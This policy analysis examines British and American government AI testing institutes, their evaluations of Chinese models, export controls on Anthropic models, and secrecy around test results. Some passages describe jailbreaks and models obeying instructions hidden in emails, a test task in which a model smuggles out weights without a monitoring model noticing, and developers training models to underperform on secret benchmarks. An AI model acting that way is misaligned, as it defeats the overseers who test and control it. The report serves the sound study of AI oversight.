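An international body would find the security objection harder to answer than Britain did. Suppose each government with access to an unreleased model had a 1% chance of leaking it or a dangerous finding from it, and that these risks were independent. The chance of at least one leak would be 1% with one foreign partner, nearly 10% with ten, and about 26% with thirty. The body could reduce the danger by testing in a single laboratory and giving its members only the conclusions, but some members might then object to paying for an institution whose evidence they couldn't examine.

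A treaty could accommodate the American wish to go first by giving the developer's home state exclusive access to a new model for a fixed period. US agencies might have ten days, for example, before the developer could share the model with the joint body. Longer delays would require a written reason. This would meet the security concern and prevent an open-ended wait like the one over Mythos 5.1. It would not satisfy an administration that believed foreigners should not test American products at all.

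Without US membership, such a promise would be worth little. Other states could demand early access together, but they would still be asking American companies to side with them against the US government. The 2026 break is therefore evidence for including the US in a joint body from the start, even if that means a narrower mandate, rather than having allies build one first and expect access to American models later.

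Britain recovered its access after a minister lobbied in private, and a country with less influence in Washington could not count on the same result. Such a country might do better under a treaty with the same rules for every member, as long as the US followed them.

### What is public about shared findings

Even if the US and UK both had access to a model, each might keep its most alarming findings to itself. Suppose British testers discover a way to make a model write working attack code for software that hospitals use. They could publish a score for the model without revealing the method. They might give the method to the developer, so that it can improve the safeguards, and tell the software's owner about the weakness the code exploits. American officials could receive all of this information, a summary or nothing.

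The 2024 memorandum provided for sharing information, and the two institutes have shared some, such as their code and Llama's answers when they tested the model with Singapore that year. But Llama was a public model and the questions were harmless. The work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 was more sensitive, but the published accounts mainly describe what the institutes told the companies and give much less detail about what the institutes told each other.

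There is no public count of the confidential reports the two governments have exchanged, and no published case in which one changed a decision because of the other's secret test result. This lack of public evidence is roughly what one would expect whether they share a little or a lot. Both have cleared staff and secure channels, and they would have good reason to keep quiet even if they were exchanging their worst findings every week.

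While the British waited for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, American agencies could have warned them about what the model could do. Reports of the dispute deal with access to models and do not mention any such warning. A summary of American findings would not have replaced British tests, since the UK institute could not have checked it and American testers might not have looked at the systems that matter most to Britain. But it would have been far better than nothing, and much less risky to share than access to the model. A treaty could at least require a state that delays other members' access to tell them promptly about any serious danger its own tests have found.

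Intelligence partners also normally follow a rule that whoever supplied information decides who else may see it. If the two institutes apply that rule to test results, Britain could not pass an American finding to an international body without US consent, even if Britain were a founding member and the danger concerned everyone. Britain could still share its own findings, subject to any confidentiality promises made to the developers.

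## What changed when the UK and US institutes were renamed?

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK institute stopped studying bias but continued to study how people might lose control of AI. The US institute took on the new task of comparing American AI with its foreign rivals. Neither government passed a law to make these changes.

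### The two announcements

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

The UK government's 2023 list of subjects for early tests included bias but not freedom of speech, so Kyle did not narrow the remit by ruling out freedom of speech. He may have wanted to reassure critics who linked AI safety with censorship, as the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did that June.

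Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government was still working on bias, but outside the institute. Developers gave their unreleased models to the institute, so the move made it less likely that anyone in government would test them for bias before release.

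Kyle kept loss of control in the remit. He told his Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and wrote in his letter that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

Lutnick announced the American change on 3 June in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, though the institute had no power to regulate anyone, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found the language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick also wanted AI systems to meet national security standards.

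| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier remit | Weapons and hacking, effects on society, safeguards, loss of control | The science of AI safety, good practice, coordination between institutions |
| Added | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office; closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory | Rivals' AI, the state of international competition, resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation |
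| Dropped or not mentioned | Bias | Loss of control, harm to society |
| Message to industry | Testing is no barrier to the market; a deal with Anthropic on growth and public services | CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in government |
| Foreign models | Test models from any country and share the results with allies | Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models |

National rivalry was part of the American institute's work before the renaming. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce wanted the rules for AI to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", a goal that allies could share. Under Lutnick, the department instead set out to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

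### What the UK institute did next

Kyle promised in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". He kept his word on loss of control. Weeks later the AI Security Institute was hiring for two teams that deal with it and planned to do and fund more research on solutions, according to its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*.

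The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025 and summarised by techUK (2025), covers six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. For autonomous systems, the institute had built 50 self-replication tasks. In one, the model has to smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a third model detecting it. The institute's alignment team wrote that no known technical safety measure would be reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.

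Work on criminal misuse was a real addition, though the first tests were simple. Researchers wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times and had a language model grade the replies. Each test used a single text question and measured whether the tested model would comply, not how useful its help was.

Some of the work on society also continued. The UK government had hired the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield in 2024 to lead it, and he was still a research director in November 2026. At that time the AI Security Institute still listed human influence and societal resilience among its subjects, along with alignment and control, but it did not list bias.

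It had begun to fade before Kyle spoke. When the AI Security Institute described its priorities after its first year, it gave manipulation and unsafe advice as its examples of effects on society, and the team responsible had started to consider crime. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes two shifts in 15 months, first from broad safety towards national security and then to the new name, which made the first shift official.

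### American reports on Chinese models

The US institute's public work changed more. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models were behind American models on performance, cost and security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When used as an agent, it was also 12 times more likely to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in material it read, such as an email, instead of its user's instructions. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist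 Party narratives as the American models did.

Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes a more careful statement from CAISI's staff, who warned that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that the report did not assert any model's superiority. The finding on cost is particularly thin because it rests on one American model that was 35% cheaper for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini.

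The developer Hartford objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that people had taken the report as proof of Chinese spying, although it contained no evidence of backdoors or malicious code in the models' weights. He is right that weak safeguards are different from a hidden backdoor, but a model that is easy to trick is still a danger to anyone who lets it read their email.

CAISI has since evaluated several more Chinese models:

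| Model | Report | Result against American models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Behind on agentic cyber and software tasks, but top on one of two maths tests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar overall to a model released about six months earlier |
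| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026, with the UK institute | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average; the best American models reached 28.5 |

CAISI's Kimi K2 report also shows that a single figure for propaganda can mislead. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. It then used a method from exam research to combine the benchmarks. Each model *i* gets an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives one half when ability equals difficulty. On the resulting scale, scoring 200 points higher triples a model's odds of solving a task.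 V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

The main weakness in CAISI's estimate of the lag is the choice of tasks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in maths but scored 32% on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5.5 scored 71%, and the 32% was an estimate from a subset of the tasks. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and other weights would give a different lag. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, the model looked about two months behind.

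The 2026 reports show little sign that the political brief distorted the results. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed its 2025 finding on cost. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model resisted every publicly known hijacking attack the testers tried. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, though it never refused to build working exploits when the request sounded innocent. Neither report has a section on party narratives. CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on cyber tasks also fits the UK institute's range of four to seven months for leading open models.

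The administration influenced which results the public sees. CAISI has published the flaws of named Chinese models, but most of its tests of unreleased American models stay private. The published reports alone therefore give a poor idea of how risky American models are.

The UK institute has also tested Chinese models. Kyle said in Munich that he had told it to test models "wherever they come from", and that Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. But by July 2026 the institute had published results on a Chinese model jointly with its US counterpart, CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's launch and four days before its weights were due to become public. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the institutes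 based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### A retreat, a protective label or a narrower job?

Some observers thought the governments were retreating from safety. Carvao, in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (2025), saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. *Position* (2026) groups both renamings with the changing titles of the international summits, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It acknowledges that each change had its own cause, and its argument is mainly about how governments presented their work in public.

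Others thought that only the names had changed and the work was the same. MacKenzie says in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the US institute's core mission continued because both parties supported it. One might go further and suppose that the new names protected the work from politicians who had come to distrust the word "safety".

A third group thought the job had shrunk to national security. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the AI industry, thought the British government was turning its attention to military and security uses of AI. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* feared that a range of harms to people and society would now go unaddressed.

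The British institute's later work best fits the view that its job narrowed. It no longer works on bias, so more than its name changed. But it does not seem to have retreated from safety, since it recruited for research on loss of control and in October 2026 published a long investigation of Mythos 5's misbehaviour. Its job also narrowed less than AI Now feared, because it still studies manipulation and the resilience of society.

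The American case is less clear. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", which fits hacking and weapons better than loss of control, which has not yet happened. CAISI's main published findings on Chinese models do not cover loss of control either. But it kept looking for flaws in American companies' safeguards, which suggests the government had not fully abandoned safety work. The US institute's job seems to have narrowed to national security and then expanded into economic competition.

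We can't tell from this record whether the new names protected the institutes. A minister who preferred security to safety would have left much the same record as one who was trying to protect the staff from attack. Private papers might show the motive, but they couldn't show what would have happened in 2025 if the institutes had kept their old names.

### How easily a government can rewrite a mandate

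Kyle changed the UK institute's remit in a speech, and Parliament got a written statement ten days later (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He could do this without legislation because an earlier minister had set up the institute without it. A government can make such changes harder through legislation, without any international body. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would write the US centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If it passed, a commerce secretary could not abolish the centre or replace its legal duties by press release.

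A treaty would usually be even harder to change, because other states would have to agree. If a treaty had copied the UK institute's 2023 list, a British minister acting alone could not have removed bias from it. But members might also have needed a new negotiation to add AI-made images of child abuse, which Kyle added in a day. If thirty members each had a 90% chance of accepting a change and decided independently, a unanimity rule would block it about 96% of the time.

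States could reduce this problem by putting only a broad purpose in the treaty and letting a majority update the list of tests. They would still have to agree on the purpose, which could not include CAISI's duties to resist foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards. American officials who kept those duties while serving on a joint body would often be working against its other members.

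A treaty would not protect every part of a mandate either, because members could refuse to fund programmes they disliked, or leave the treaty if they disliked the whole mandate.

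## Who now tests models for the US government, and who sees the results?

CAISI still tests frontier models for the US government, but in June 2026 President Trump assigned the National Security Agency (NSA), the defence department's signals intelligence agency, to decide which models need special scrutiny for their hacking abilities. The public sees little of either body's work. Officials reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing its model reviews, and the White House has refused to publish the framework that now governs testing before release.

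The administration started the year with little interest in oversight. By early May it was reportedly considering whether the government should clear new models in advance. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described CAISI's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as part of a sharp change in approach. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of those agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

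### The executive order of 2 June

Trump ultimately chose a voluntary framework rather than requiring clearance. In *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), he gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) 60 days to design it. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but he did not put Commerce in charge.

The scheme centres on "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold in classified tests. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If it will be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and then help officials choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water.

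The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the government could have a model well over a month before the public does. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The UK institute would need at least about 30 days to put a worrying model through all three tiers of its testing.

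| Body | Role in 2026 |
|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers |
| NSA (defence department) | Helps build the classified hacking tests and decides which models are covered |
| Treasury | Helps design the framework and leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Helps design the framework and directs the defence of civilian government systems |
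| Office of the National Cyber Director (White House) | Advises on which models are covered and holds documents on the framework |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce Department) | Runs export controls, which can force a company to cut off foreign users |

The order covers only hacking, so it would leave out a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

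The NSA also has nobody to check its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The organisation wants the defence department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so they would have little reason to please a developer. But they depend on the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they would be a weaker check on the agency than on the companies.

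### The halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The stated worry was that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing privately. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

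The instruction's scope is unclear. In July CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the second jointly with the UK institute. The Kimi report compares the model with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but does not name them in its text. By 8 November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Perhaps officials exempted Chinese models at first and later stopped those reports too, but the administration has not explained its policy.

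Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that CAISI's reports help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary in August why CAISI could not publish its assessments. He was particularly concerned that its latest reports on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, which CAISI was supposed to study under Trump's AI Action Plan.

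Khanna's complaint weakens the security explanation for the halt, because a report on how often a chatbot repeats party slogans would not help a hacker. CAISI may have dropped the subject for lack of staff or interest, but if officials did block such reports, they were withholding more than dangerous technical detail.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic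 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The department did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to firms selling chips to China, usually about particular customers, but had never used one so broadly.

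Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company said officials had described it only verbally, and that it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

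Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor, and the government may have known more than it told the company. Amazon had separately raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). But someone could easily have tested part of the dispute by giving the same code to Fable 5, with the jailbreak, and to several rival models, then comparing the flaws each found. If the rivals had done as well, withdrawing Fable alone would have protected very little.

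CAISI could have run such a comparison. It seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, joined technical meetings with Anthropic afterwards. But Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among people close to Trump, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Transformer also notes that the companies' safety documents for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, so this is better evidence of its low profile than of poor work.

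In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of technology reaching the wrong hands, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with the government. He also described two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Lutnick did not publish a test showing what had changed in the model.

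### An unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office nonetheless declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The same office made the September request to hold new models back from the UK institute.

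Developers that take part presumably know what they agreed to, but outsiders don't know how long the government actually keeps each model, what happens if it finds a danger, or whether any ally may see the result. Disclosing these terms wouldn't obviously help an attacker, so the government could publish them and keep the tests classified.

Responsibility has kept moving since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees might soften or suppress findings to please the industry, but others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Cairncross left on 19 November after clashes with other officials over AI security, which Geller (2026) reports in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*. Jay Clayton,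 the intelligence chief, was then chosen to run the cyber office temporarily while keeping his intelligence and AI duties, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*.

CISA's role also seems to have shrunk. Trump's June order gave it a leading part in designing the framework, but by November public discussion of his new AI task force did not mention it. Experts consulted by Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, feared that without CISA the task force would struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. CISA's work requires it to tell companies what to fix, so its absence may also mean that fewer people outside government learn what the tests find.

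### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

Outside auditors could do some of that monitoring, and they might see things that CAISI's tests miss. Testing a finished model can measure its capabilities, but an auditor inside the company might find out whether staff reported a dangerous result and whether managers acted on it. The value of these audits would depend on who chose the auditors and who read their reports, and the public would gain little if the company did both.

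### How voluntary is it?

On paper, American developers can refuse nearly all of this. CAISI's agreements, the June framework and the accord are all voluntary, and Trump's order says its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. The exception was the export-control letter, which was legally binding. Although it was aimed at foreign access, Americans lost access to the models too.

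That letter changes what a developer might risk by refusing. A developer deciding in August whether to join the framework knew that ten days after Trump ruled out licensing, his Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's best models without publishing a reason. It also knew that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The developer could conclude that cooperating was safer without anyone threatening it. Lawfare's October analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

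This goes a little too far, since one binding order and one request do not show that every developer needs permission. A real licensing system would also have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. The American arrangement is lighter than licensing for companies the White House favours, but possibly harsher for others. The defence department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk that year, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was targeting the company. Anthropic accepted that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

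### What needs to stay secret?

There are good reasons to classify some results. Publishing a working attack before the software's owners have fixed the flaw would be reckless. Secret benchmarks are also harder to cheat, because developers who knew exactly which tasks decided whether a model was covered could train it to do slightly worse on those tasks while leaving its other hacking abilities intact.

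But secrecy doesn't remove the danger. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. If nobody outside can examine a test, an error in it may also last for years. In the Network's first joint exercise, three competent institutes got different scores on school maths and found the causes only by reading one another's code. The NSA's testers could make similar mistakes on much harder tasks, and fewer people would be able to notice them.

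Allies would also have to allow for political interference. Suppose an honest test passes 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, so that a safe model is 9.5 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If an ally thinks there is a 30% chance that officials would announce a pass whatever the test found, that ratio falls to about 2.6, even if the testers did excellent work. Publishing the method and some of the data would help restore the result's value as evidence, because outsiders could then check whether the verdict followed from the test.

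The British and American report on Kimi K3 shows how much testers can publish safely. On a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the Chinese model never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result. The best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. UK AISI and CAISI published these numbers, the limits of the test and a breakdown by stage of attack without printing an attack. They also disclosed that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. That disclosure could attract criminals, but anyone with access to the model could soon have found this out.

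CAISI could report on American models in the same way, delaying publication when a flaw needs to be fixed first. The UK institute already publishes results for named American models. The strongest security argument therefore justifies withholding the attacks, the unrepaired flaws and the secret test questions, but not every score or the framework's rules.

### What could an international body build on?

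If the US kept all its findings classified, an international body would have to do most of its own testing. It could start with open-weight models and public benchmarks, such as the one used on Kimi K3, and learn from the UK institute's published work. But public benchmarks become less useful once developers train on them, and the body would not have access to the most important American models unless the developers and the US government agreed to share them.

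The June letter shows how completely Washington could withdraw that agreement. The letter covered foreign nationals inside the US, so even if an international body had built its laboratory in California, most of its staff would have lost access to the models on the same afternoon as everyone else. A treaty would need a matching exemption in American export law for the body's testers, and would need to specify who could suspend that exemption and for how long.

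It might be easier to get members just to tell the body whenever they decide that a model has passed a national danger threshold, without revealing the tests. This would be new, because Trump's order provides for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and does not mention allies. From a simple yes or no, other governments would know when to strengthen their defences. The body could also compare these decisions with public scores. If two models did equally well on public hacking tests but only one was declared dangerous, it could ask why.

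That comparison would catch only crude errors or favouritism. To check a classified verdict properly, the international body would need a few experts with security clearances, drawn from several countries, who could read the tests and the model's answers and report whether the conclusion was sound. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors is a domestic version of this. The US would probably accept British experts long before Chinese ones, and China would have little reason to open its own tests to Americans. For those two countries, the body might have to design its own tests and run them on both sides' models under the same rules.

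## Have staff, budgets and legal footing lasted?

The UK and US institutes have both lasted longer than the governments that founded them, although neither has a law of its own to protect it. The British institute has grown from dozens of staff to hundreds under three prime ministers from two parties. Congress has given the American institute the same $10 million a year since 2024, and three people headed it between April and July 2026.

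### The UK institute under three prime ministers

All the sums in this table are plans that ministers announced, not records of what the institute spent. Dashes mark gaps.

| Year | Budget | Staff | Director | Governing party | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million to start | – | Oliver Ilott | Conservative | Ministerial decision; science department |
| 2024 | Pledge to keep the 2024–25 level until 2030 | Dozens | Ilott | Conservative, then Labour from July | Unchanged |
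| 2025 | £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30 | – | Ilott, then Adam Beaumont (interim) | Labour | Unchanged |
| 2026 | A further £120 million | Over 100 technical staff by March; hundreds in all | Beaumont, then Henry de Zoete from August | Labour | Ministerial decision; Cabinet Office from July |

Labour inherited the institute from Sunak in July 2024 and kept funding it. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged the £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to Out-Law News, and DSIT includes it in its research budget for the four years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year. In October 2026 her successor, John Healey, added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents this as part of a wider package on AI threats. If the institute spent the new money over the same four years,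 its average budget would rise to £90 million a year.

The institute has also survived the loss of its parent department. In July 2026 Burnham broke up DSIT, the science department, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* says the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet would also have an AI Taskforce to run the government's overall AI strategy. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up "a mistake" because it split digital policy among three departments with wider briefs. The institute probably gained from the move, since it is now closer to the prime minister.

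Liam Byrne's committee asked for a meeting with the institute in July and got no confirmation until September, when the institute offered a date on which MPs would be away. In a letter to de Zoete, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. The institute was moving to another department and changing directors at the time, which may explain the delay. But Parliament did not create the institute, so no founding statute sets out when it must report to MPs.

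Most leadership changes have kept experienced people close to the institute. Ilott, the founding director, was promoted in August 2025 to oversee all of the department's AI work, including the institute. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen the institute's links with the intelligence agencies. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he returned to GCHQ in August 2026, when de Zoete took over.

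De Zoete's career is good evidence that the institute has support in both main parties. He was the digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the EU. He later became AI adviser to Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, and led the work of setting up the institute, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. A Labour government hired him as a part-time adviser in March 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*), and five months later he was running the institute.

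Jade Leung's departure from full-time work is a more serious loss. She was the institute's chief technology officer and, from August 2025, also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Geoffrey Irving was also no longer chief scientist by then. The institute therefore entered its fourth year without its founding director, longtime chief technology officer or former chief scientist in their old posts.

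### How the UK institute finds its staff

Ministers designed the institute to work like a start-up inside government, and it hired quickly from the beginning. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the people the institute recruited in its first 81 days had more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies. CAIF, a foundation that hired its first chief executive from the institute in October 2026, says the institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds over the previous two years.

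Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than private companies. They cite the Civil Service Commission's support for urgent and specialist recruitment. They call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, for instance by having the institute fund other people's research.

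The institute may have been able to recruit despite low pay because it offers things that are rare elsewhere, such as unreleased models from competing companies and a direct route to ministers. If so, the interruption of September 2026 threatened its staffing as well as its tests, because researchers who joined to study the newest models would have less reason to stay without access to them.

The government has shown little interest in giving the institute legal powers. When an MP asked about this in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI at the point of use, according to UK Parliament. A year later the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, praised the institute's technical ability but found it disconnected from regulatory action. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)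 reports that the research body wanted a dedicated regulator with power to compel access to models and set conditions for their release. Parliament could create such a regulator without giving the institute its own statute.

### The US institute's flat budget

The American figures are the amounts that Congress or another part of the government made available, and the centre may have spent less. Each US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

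| Year | Budget | Staff | Director | Governing party | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | – | Democratic | Part of NIST's response to an executive order |
| 2024 | $10 million | – | First leader appointed in February | Democratic | Unchanged |
| 2025 | $10 million, plus part of a $10 million loan | – | – | Republican from January | Part of NIST; no statute |
| 2026 | $10 million, plus the rest of the loan | – | Collin Burns, then Chris Fall, then Arvind Raman (acting) | Republican | Part of NIST; no statute |

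Congress has treated CAISI as a small project throughout. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* reports that the centre's funding stayed at $10 million in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, although its workload grew considerably. Congress was more generous to CAISI's parent agency, NIST, giving it $1.85 billion for 2026, 21% more than the administration had proposed, according to Almeida (2026), in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*.

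The loan came from a federal fund for modernising technology. The think tank IFP estimates that the centre had about $15 million in 2026, counting half of the loan in that year, so roughly a third of its money was temporary. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, including $16 million to expand work such as rapid tests of frontier models and evaluations of Chinese ones. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year and that one able to do everything in Trump's AI Action Plan would need $84 million.

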